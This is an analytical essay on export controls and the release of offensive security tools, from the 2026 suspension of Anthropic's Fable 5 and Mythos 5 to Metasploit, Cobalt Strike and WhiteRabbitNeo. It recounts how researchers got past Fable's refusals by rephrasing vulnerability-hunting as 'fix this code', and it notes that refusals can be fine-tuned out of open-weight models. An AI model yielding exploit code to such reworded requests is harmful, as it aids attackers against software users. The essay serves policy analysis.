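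In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The rule also capped chip exports to many countries. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". By June 2026, the control list still had no entry for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

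On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people.

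On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Moussouris read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had asked Fable to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

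The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company (Axios, 2026, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

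At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give access to either model to anyone abroad, or to anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including its own employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

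### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what they would use the models for. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with the company.

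Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who gave a different reason on the day of the order. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Securing those systems first is a sensible aim for a temporary control, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing organisations that were using it to find flaws before attackers did.

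In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited the evaluation to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, because the law did not require such a review for a letter of this kind.

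The general case for the government is stronger than the evidence it has offered. The lawyer Dilyn Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always applied to software and know-how as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use technology they exist for. If a government suspects that the safeguards on the most capable hacking model on the market have failed, it may also be right to stop access first and investigate afterwards, since it can restore the service if it is wrong.

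Nationality was a strange criterion, however. The order would have let an American criminal who knew Amazon's method keep using Fable while cutting off British hospitals that had been using it. The shutdown covered misuse by Americans only because Anthropic had no way to distinguish users by nationality.

### The protest and the restoration

More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the order. They argued that other models could also find flaws and write exploits, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they called the order a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. The signatories disagreed about whether to regulate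 AI but agreed that any controls should be based on scientific evaluation and public rule-making.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress also raised the question of availability in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether his department had tested them all against one standard.

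Anthropic ran some of those comparisons itself and found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the one exploit demonstration. On these results, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, so its marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought the behaviour was ordinary. The comparison doesn't rule out a more persistent attacker reaching the abilities that set Mythos apart. By the end of June, nobody had found a general way past Fable's safeguards.

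On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" in the company's work with the government (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model.

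### Moussouris's comparison with Wassenaar

Moussouris argued that the order repeated the error of 2013, when the Wassenaar negotiators aimed at spyware but also covered vulnerability reports and incident response. She thought Lutnick had treated a model's ability to repair code as a weapon, and she joked about printing T-shirts that declared the request "fix this code" to be a munition. A model must find a flaw to fix it, and a test that proves the repair works may be most of an exploit. She therefore thought that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour described in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defence.

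Her description of the technical problem is good, and the new classifier partly confirmed it. After Fable returned, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that its stricter filters were hindering ordinary security work, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American companies to tighten their filters to avoid a similar letter. If they do, the order's longest-lasting effect will be on product design, much as the export limit of the 1990s led companies to build encryption that complied with it.

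The legal problems differ more than she allows. The 2013 wording was a general definition that covered things nobody had meant to include, and better wording largely fixed it. Lutnick named two models, so it was clear what he was controlling. Critics objected to the thin evidence, how quickly he acted and the number of users he cut off, and a clearer definition would not have fixed any of these.

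Moussouris also wrote that restricting the models did "nothing to impede attackers". That is probably true of the flaws in Amazon's report, which several other models could find. The claim is less convincing for Mythos-level hacking, which Anthropic said no other model could match that June. Attackers who hoped to get at those abilities through Fable lost the chance for 18 days, though nobody has shown that any were close to succeeding.

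### GLM-5.2 and the limits of the example

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to all subscribers to its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Opponents of the order often cited the release because of its timing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call it "the market's reply" and say Z.ai was deliberately responding to American policy.

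Z.ai may well have chosen its marketing with the order in mind, but it must have developed GLM-5.2 earlier, since a model with 753 billion weights takes a long time to train. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on 14 June, in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), that Z.ai had begun testing the model with some subscribers a couple of days before the wider launch. The coincidence does show that a foreign alternative may appear soon after an American restriction, at least for customers who don't need the best model. GLM-5.2 could reportedly spot many of the same flaws as Mythos, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, saw no indication that it could combine them into working attacks by itself.

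The order probably helped open-weight models in another way. Kahn reports that more businesses, even in the United States, began to talk about using them, because a government can't switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. Several European politicians drew the same conclusion about depending on American services. It is too early to say how many customers have moved to open-weight models.

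This is little evidence about whether controls on published weights would work. Lutnick's letter took effect within five hours because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Had Anthropic published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived, and the letter would not have removed their copies. Restoring access would also have been pointless, because the people who cared most would never have lost it. Opponents of restrictions on open weights can fairly cite the episode as a warning about hasty decisions and angry customers. But neither they nor supporters, who might point to how quickly the models disappeared, can cite it as a test of such restrictions.

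Export controls are easiest to enforce on hosted services, but the government's legal authority is clearest for unpublished weights that a developer wants to send to someone abroad. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and the Harvard Law Review essay doubts that sending a prompt and reading the answer amounts to receiving the model's technology. A user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Handing over the weights probably does count as an export, but the rules exempt material that is already public. A company that objected to the order sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

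### Where export controls could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can still stop something from moving. Asking where controls can work is more useful than asking whether they work in general.

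The most obvious time to apply controls is before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. The January 2025 rule did not do this. Doing so would mean requiring a licence to publish, which raises free-speech questions that the encryption cases never settled. Applying nationality rules to open models after release looks much worse. As Just Security notes, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end the models' openness and still do little about domestic misuse.

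Chips are another candidate for export controls, since a country that can't get enough of them will struggle to train a frontier model to publish. Graylin and Rosenwasser think chip controls have already failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. They may be right, but the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions. Their argument resembles the claim that surveys of foreign encryption products proved the old export rules useless.

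American controls can at most delay Chinese models, but the Chinese government could stop their release. China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. A Chinese control on model weights could still let foreigners use the models through a website or an app, the kind of access that Lutnick cut off in June.

Such a control would come too late for GLM-5.2, because anyone who has the weights can keep them and pass them on. It could still prevent the release of the next strong model. Americans who oppose restrictions because they expect an equally good Chinese model to always be available are therefore relying on Beijing to keep allowing the releases.

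## Metasploit: publishing working exploits

Metasploit is a free exploit framework, a toolkit that packages exploits with the software needed to use them. Security testers use it to break into systems with the owner's permission, and attackers use it too. HD Moore, an American security researcher, released the first version in October 2003 with 11 exploits. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still gives away the main version.

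Many security professionals were hostile to Metasploit at first, but it later became a standard tool for security testers. That makes it an attractive precedent for people who want to publish model weights. But nobody has measured whether Metasploit prevented more break-ins than it helped attackers commit.

### How the framework works

An attack with an exploit usually has two parts. The first uses a flaw to make the target run the attacker's instructions. The second, called the payload, is the instructions themselves, which might open a remote command line or just confirm that the attack worked. Researchers often wrote both parts as one program for one flaw, so anyone who wanted a different result had to rewrite the program.

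Metasploit keeps exploits and payloads in separate modules. The user picks an exploit, a payload and a target and fills in some settings, and the framework assembles and runs the attack. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and about 27 payloads, which gave roughly 500 possible combinations, though not every payload works with every exploit. Anyone who wrote a new exploit could use the existing payloads immediately.

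Metasploit's modular design greatly reduces the skill needed to use a known flaw. Once an expert has made an exploit reliable, others can run it without understanding how it works. They still need to find a system that has the flaw, get past any other defences and know what to do once they are in.

### The defenders' case

Administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix. Companies fixed only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a typical month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). Scanners often identify these flaws by a program's version number, so they also report some that a particular setup makes harmless. An administrator can run a working exploit against the company's own server to show a reluctant manager that the flaw matters, then run it again after the repair to check that the flaw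 is gone. Instructors also use such tools to train new staff on realistic attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Tools Provide Low-cost Development Options for Cyber-criminals*.

The list of modules also helps defenders predict which flaws will be attacked. Jacobs and colleagues found attempted attacks in December 2022 on 60.5% of the 1,905 flaws that had a Metasploit module, compared with 53.2% of those on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The Metasploit list also included 14.9% of all the flaws attacked that month, compared with 5.9% for the government's list. A company using only one of these lists to decide what to patch would have done better with Metasploit's, although some of the attacks it would have prevented may have happened only because the modules existed.

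### SATAN and Firesheep

Defenders of public tools also argue that releasing them forces people to fix weaknesses they would otherwise ignore. Two other tools that alarmed people when they came out allow a rough test of this claim.

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, in April 1995. It scanned computers for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them, but did not break into the computers. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. The predicted wave of break-ins did not come, perhaps partly because Farmer and Venema had announced the release in advance and response teams had published advice on preparing for it.

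Widespread repairs did not follow either. In late 1996, 20 months after SATAN's release, Farmer checked about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found potentially serious weaknesses in nearly two-thirds. The results might have been worse without SATAN, but most of these organisations had not fixed their systems even though the tool was free and famous.

Firesheep had more success. Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, released it in October 2010 as an add-on for the Firefox browser. Many websites encrypted the page where users logged in but not the pages that followed. The browser then sent the session cookie, which identifies a logged-in user, unencrypted, so anyone on the same open wireless network could copy it. Firesheep listed the people whose cookies it had captured and let its user enter their accounts with a double click. People downloaded it more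 than 100,000 times in about a day. Robert Graham, a security researcher, had demonstrated tools for the same attack in 2007, but they were harder to use and few websites had responded.

Facebook introduced optional encryption of the whole session in January 2011, and Twitter followed in March. Twitter made encryption the default in February 2012, 16 months after Firesheep's release. Facebook began doing the same for North American users in November 2012 and finished for all users in July 2013.

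The timing suggests that Firesheep hastened the optional settings, but companies had other reasons too. Gmail had made encryption the default in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep and just after Google disclosed an attack aimed at the accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Facebook was dealing with the mass theft of Tunisian users' passwords when it introduced its option. Encryption was also coming to require less computing power, and Google reported in 2010 that it used less than 1% of the processing power on its mail servers. The defaults that arrived in 2012 and 2013 are therefore weak evidence of Firesheep's effect.

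Who could make the repair probably matters more than how the tools differed. A few large companies, each with a reputation to lose, could protect hundreds of millions of people from Firesheep. Thousands of administrators had to fix the problems SATAN found, and many of them had never heard of it. Metasploit falls between the two, since one software maker can write a patch but every customer has to install it.

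### Who uses the tools for attacks

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, set out to map which attackers used public offensive tools. He compiled dozens of open-source code libraries into the forms they might take inside malware, then searched Intezer's database for matches (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). This method finds borrowed code even when the attacker has removed the tool's name.

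The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Intezer checked 80 projects against thousands of malware samples already linked to particular groups. Intezer added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. The tools' users ranged from ransomware gangs to government agencies. They most often borrowed remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a machine remotely, and libraries for loading code into a computer's memory. Some understood the code they copied so poorly that they left in text that gave them away.

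More capable groups had other reasons to use public tools. Turla, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence, had used Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its attacks. If defenders caught it at that point, they found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

We can't tell from the map what these groups would have done without public tools. Litvak thought that criminals borrowed code mainly because they had less money than governments, so the tools probably saved them more work. He did not try to measure the saving, and he told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits to defenders were also lacking.

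Metasploit is still popular with attackers more than 20 years after its release. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found over 10,000 servers that controlled malware on other people's machines. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, were the most common software on them, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Kaspersky's *Vulnerability reports* (2026) shows Metasploit back at the top of a similar ranking in the first quarter of 2026, and Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) lists it among the top four in the next quarter. These rankings may overstate the share of attacks that use well-known tools, because investigators recognise them more easily than private ones.

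### Published exploits and later attacks

Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 catalogued flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. The median delay before publication was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits appeared much later.

Attackers use those flaws far more often than the rest. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) looked at flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 to find what predicted an attack within a year.

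| Flaws | Number | Attacked within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published proof-of-concept code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit in Metasploit or one of two commercial frameworks | 283 | 37.1% |

A flaw with a framework exploit was therefore ten times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw. But only about 105 of the 921 flaws that attackers used, or 11%, had a framework exploit.

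The tenfold difference also doesn't mean that publication caused ten times as many attacks. Researchers prefer to write exploits for serious, easily reached flaws in popular software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of them in popular products. Regardless of what researchers publish, attackers will use half of the flaws in popular products and 1% of the other 900. Researchers publish exploits for 80 of the flaws in popular products and 100 of the others.

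Attackers then use 41 of the 180 flaws with public exploits (23%) and 18 of the 820 without (about 2%). They are about ten times as likely to use a flaw if it has a public exploit, even though publishing the exploits had no effect.

Jacobs and colleagues reduced this problem with a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each feature of a flaw predicts attacks when the other features are held constant. A framework exploit had a coefficient of 2.00, meaning that the odds of an attack were $e^{2.00}$, or about 7.4, times higher. The regression controlled for the software's maker and the type of flaw, among other things, but not for how many organisations had the product exposed to the internet. People may also write a module because attackers are already using a flaw. The paper uses exploit code to predict attacks, which works whether the code leads to the attacks or the attacks lead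 to the code.

Both EPSS papers rely mostly on data from sensors that detect the signatures of known attacks. A public exploit makes it easier to write a signature, so the sensors may miss more attacks on flaws that have no public exploit. The sensors also can't distinguish attackers from researchers, though Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity.

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, concludes that releasing an exploit before the patch harms defenders. Kenna, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the study, which covers almost 60,000 flaws and uses records from nearly 500 organisations. When the exploit came first, organisations took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw, compared with 53 days when the patch came first, and detection signatures also arrived later.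 These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an early exploit frightens people into acting faster.

The study's evidence on attacks is less convincing. Measured from the patch's release, attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the exploit preceded the patch. But if a patch is late, attacks will look early by this measure even if the exploit had no effect on them. The study also found nearly 15 times as much attack activity against exploited flaws with public exploit code as against those without it, and almost 30 times as much among flaws that let attackers run code remotely. Limiting the comparison to these flaws accounts for one difference between the two groups, but not for how popular the software is.

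Publishing before the patch is also uncommon. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* examined 11,079 public exploits for catalogued flaws and found that 14% appeared before the patch. On average, the exploits appeared 37 days after the patch. The Kenna findings therefore support waiting for a patch more than they support never publishing exploits.

More recent figures show how often attackers do without public exploit code. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) identified 215 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2026, of which 66 (31%) had public exploits. Ransomware gangs are often skilled enough to attack without published exploits. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) found that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

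Condon also counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. Attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by December. Many of the exploits were AI-generated code that didn't work or was fake, so a published exploit is a weaker sign that attackers will use a flaw than it was when Householder and colleagues found one exploit for every 24 flaws. A tested Metasploit module probably still deserves more attention than other published exploits.

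Public exploits probably cause some additional attacks, because they save attackers work and Litvak found attackers reusing public code. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the raw comparisons exaggerate it.

### The dispute over releasing offensive tools

Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish working exploits, and neither side denies that attackers use them. Critics say that publication gives attackers free research and development. Without it, they argue, attackers would have to spend time and money writing a reliable exploit or remote-control program, and some would give up. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* warns that professional testers can unintentionally supply criminals with methods and tools.

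Supporters reply that criminals share tools among themselves anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep them from people who follow the rules. Testers need up-to-date techniques to test whether a company could withstand a real attack, and students need something to practise on. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that publication helps defenders prepare for newly discovered techniques.

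Each argument is right about a different kind of attacker. Turla could have written its own first-stage tool and chose Metasploit partly for concealment, so publication adds little to what a group like that can do. Criminals who paste in code without understanding it probably could not have written a substitute, so publication adds a good deal to what they can do, though they are also easier to stop.

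Litvak had more doubts about remote-control tools than about the rest, because they come with everything an intruder needs for the next break-in. An administrator who wants to prove that a server has a flaw needs only an exploit and a harmless payload. Large companies testing whether their staff would notice an intruder do need realistic remote-control software, but there are fewer of them, and they might be able to get it from a vendor that checks its customers.

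Researchers can also compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can wait for the patch, leave time for people to install it, and publish detection rules along with the exploit. Litvak himself showed how to catch attackers who use public tools, by writing detection rules from the tools' code. Intezer found many almost undetected samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, by searching for a public memory-loading library that the group had borrowed.

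Some researchers, however, publish working exploits before the vendor has patched the flaw. Kaspersky describes one, known as Nightmare Eclipse, who did this with several Windows flaws in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky expects more such cases. The Kenna evidence provides little justification for them.

### WhiteRabbitNeo and the comparison with weights

WhiteRabbitNeo is an open-weight model trained to find flaws in a customer's systems, write exploits for them and suggest repairs. Its main sponsor is Kindo, which sells software for managing AI tools. SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, which covered version 2.5 in late 2024, reports that Andy Manoske, a Kindo vice-president, said the model's makers thought of it as "an open source AI version of Metasploit". They left out the refusals found in most commercial models, which Manoske said prevent companies from asking about the security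 of their own networks.

Metasploit and released model weights both package expert knowledge for people who have less of it, and both serve testers and attackers. Nobody can withdraw either once it is released. SecurityWeek expected security teams to accept the model as they had accepted Metasploit, arguing that attackers had turned out to write their own exploits as fast as Metasploit could supply them. The figures on exploited flaws support this for capable attackers but provide little evidence about less capable ones.

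WhiteRabbitNeo may also help defenders more than Metasploit does. A Metasploit module can show that a server is vulnerable, but the administrator then has to work out what to do. WhiteRabbitNeo can also suggest a firewall rule or a safer configuration, which would help a small company without security staff if the advice is correct.

A Metasploit module exploits a particular known flaw, so it becomes worthless once every system is patched. In practice, patching is slow. The Kenna study found that organisations needed about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. In 2026, attackers were still using Microsoft Office flaws from 2017. Each patched system still reduces the module's value, but no single patch does the same to a model that can exploit other flaws.

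A capable model can also find previously unknown flaws, for which no patch exists. Recorded Future notes that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to Kaspersky, researchers also used AI to find the Dirty Frag flaws in Linux, which attackers began exploiting soon after publication. A search like Mozilla's can help defenders enormously if they do it before attackers do. Metasploit never gave either side this ability, so we can't tell from its record which side would find new flaws first.

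The early evidence on AI-discovered flaws is mildly encouraging. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. But the sample includes only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds one with a private copy of a model has no reason to report it.

Defenders can recognise Metasploit's standard code because everyone downloads the same modules. Manoske said WhiteRabbitNeo tries to preserve this advantage by writing exploits that are hard to disguise, since "genuine pentesters don't need obfuscation". Some pentesters do need it to test whether a company's security products catch disguised malware, and Metasploit includes modules for that purpose. The safeguard is also easy to remove from an open-weight model by fine-tuning. A model can write the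 same attack differently each time, which makes signatures less useful, but the attacker still has to steal passwords or copy out large amounts of data. Recorded Future advises defenders to watch for this behaviour rather than rely on the first alert.

A Metasploit module is also easier to replace than a general-purpose model. A competent researcher can often write a module for a known flaw in days or weeks. WhiteRabbitNeo was also fairly cheap to make, but only because its developers fine-tuned general-purpose models that larger companies had already trained and published. If Kindo had kept WhiteRabbitNeo private, someone else could have made a similar model from the same weights. The comparison with Metasploit therefore fits the release of a specialised version of an already public model much better than it fits the original release of the general-purpose model, which supplies most of the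 ability.

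## Cobalt Strike and leaked attack code: copies that cannot be recalled

Anyone could download Metasploit from the start. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, tried to keep it from criminals by selling only to vetted buyers, but criminals got it anyway. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found Cobalt Strike in 28% of the break-ins it investigated in 2021 but only 2% of those in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Some of that fall followed a legal and police campaign against pirated copies, which shows how much control an owner can regain after losing a tool.

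### What the vendor sold, and to whom

The American security researcher Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 through his company, Strategic Cyber. The software company HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought it in 2020. Metasploit is best known for getting testers into a network, while Cobalt Strike is mainly for what they do once inside. The tester installs a small program called Beacon on a client's computer and controls it through a server. Beacon can run commands, copy files and record keystrokes. The exercise shows whether the client's staff notice an intruder and how they respond. Fortra writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", which is also why criminals want it.

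Fortra checks every order and trial request for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the product. It compares foreign buyers with US government lists of prohibited parties and reports its export sales to the government. The trial version is worse at evading defences. Licensed copies put a customer identifier in the files they generate, which can sometimes link a misused copy to its buyer.

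Strategic Cyber described one request that failed these checks. A detective in a small-town police department appeared to want a trial, and the company refused because it couldn't see why such a small force would need one. A few days later it received an oddly written reply from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that somebody had hacked the department's printer, and it called the department to say so.

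Vetting works only on people who ask the vendor for a copy. Others stole older versions and "cracked" them by removing the licence checks. The Hacker News (2022) reported that Google had identified 34 cracked releases by November 2022, the oldest of which had shipped ten years earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases YARA Rules to detect and deter malicious Cobalt Strike attacks* (2022) adds that someone allegedly leaked the source code in 2020. Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies became the "go-to" intrusion tool from the mid-2010s. Free guides and training videos made for paying customers helped criminals with little skill or money use the pirated copies.

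In March 2021 the vendor conceded in a statement to a human rights organisation that the product would inevitably "occasionally be misappropriated" (Cobalt Strike, 2021). Mandiant had found Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload, in 24% of its investigations the year before. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that gangs deployed with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Attackers also used cracked copies against Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service, and so did groups working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran in their own operations.

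### Taking down the servers

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. When the three find a server, they notify its hosting company or a national response team, which takes it offline, so the infected computers lose contact with the attacker. The legal case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals had altered Fortra's software and abused Microsoft's.

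Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft predicted that criminals would respond to the takedowns by moving their servers to other hosts, according to TechTarget (2023), and said the companies would seek a permanent injunction. In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led a larger effort, Operation Morpheus, against 690 malicious Cobalt Strike servers at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the servers (86%) were offline.

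In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. ITPro reports that Fortra had also been getting copies removed from file-sharing sites and social media. Fortra did not publish the counts behind its 80% figure.

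Mandiant's figures come from break-ins it investigated, so they are less dependent on how hard anyone was looking for servers.

| Year | Investigations with Beacon | Action against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | Google publishes detection rules in November |
| 2023 | 10% | Court order in March |
| 2024 | 5% | Operation Morpheus in June |
| 2025 | 2% | Takedowns continue |

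Half of the fall came before the court order, and Google's rules appeared too late to explain much of it. Security products were getting better at recognising Beacon, and some attackers had already switched to rivals such as Brute Ratel by November 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*. The campaign may well have prolonged the decline, but it can't have caused all of it.

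### Why other counts still put it first

Companies that scan the internet for attackers' servers report much less encouraging results. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounts for more than half of the servers detected for offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Some of that drop occurred because the company had begun tracking more tools, and the number of Cobalt Strike detections fell only slightly. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts over 6,000 addresses used by Cobalt Strike servers during 2025, far more than for any other tool, and finds no sign that anything has displaced it.

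These figures can be at least partly reconciled with Fortra's and Mandiant's. Scanners also pick up servers that belong to paying customers. Takedowns can inflate a yearly count of addresses, because an attacker who loses a server every two weeks and sets up another will use 26 addresses in a year. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) finds that Cobalt Strike servers are much shorter-lived than those of Viper, another attack tool. Mandiant's share depends on which victims hire Mandiant. In 2025, the malware Mandiant saw most often came from a single extortion campaign against users of Oracle's business software.

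Cobalt Strike probably plays a much smaller part in serious break-ins than it did in 2021, but many people still misuse it. Recorded Future describes a campaign from the first half of 2026, StrikeShark, in which attackers used Beacon alongside 13 software flaws.

A fall in the use of one tool also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in attacks. Bridewell finds attackers spreading to Sliver, which is free, and to Brute Ratel, whose maker also vets buyers. Criminals had cracked Brute Ratel by late 2022. Mandiant found the Beacon equivalent from AdaptixC2, a free testing framework, in 5% of its ransomware cases in 2025. Attackers in those cases also relied more on legitimate administration tools than on malware. The campaign against Cobalt Strike made life harder for people who used it, but nobody has shown how many of them stopped attacking rather than switching tools.

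### What made partial recovery possible

Fortra has not recalled the cracked copies that criminals hold, but it and the police can disrupt how those copies are used. Beacon is of little value unless it can reach its server, which usually has to be on the public internet. Investigators can find these servers by sending requests to millions of addresses and looking for the distinctive way a Cobalt Strike server answers. Recorded Future (2021) noted that many attackers made this easier by keeping the default settings. Criminals also reuse servers across victims, so taking down one server can interrupt several break-ins.

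Cobalt Strike's owner kept improving it, which helped defenders. Cracked copies were typically at least one release behind, SecurityWeek reports, so Google could write 165 detection rules that matched old versions but not the current one. Defenders could therefore block most pirated copies without blocking authorised tests. They can't separate the two this way when a tool is free, because criminals and testers can both run the latest version.

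### Hidden Tear, Mirai and Babuk

Attack code is harder to contain when it spreads as source code, since anyone can alter it and pass it off as their own. Three releases between 2015 and 2021 show how quickly people reuse such code and what defenders gain from reading it.

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published Hidden Tear, a small working ransomware program meant for teaching. He later said he had deliberately made its encryption keys easy to guess, so that he could decrypt files locked by amateurs' copies. By the end of the year criminals were spreading a version through a hacked website in Paraguay. According to Trend Micro, this version saved the key to a file and then encrypted that file, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the victims' files. Kaspersky had found about two dozen samples derived from Hidden Tear by February 2016.

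Sen's trap worked on some copyists. Michael Gillespie, who writes free tools for ransomware victims, used the weak keys to build a tool that recovered files from many variants. But a copyist who understood the code could replace the key generator, and anyone could then copy the repaired version. Someone with the skill can likewise remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and anyone can then copy the altered model.

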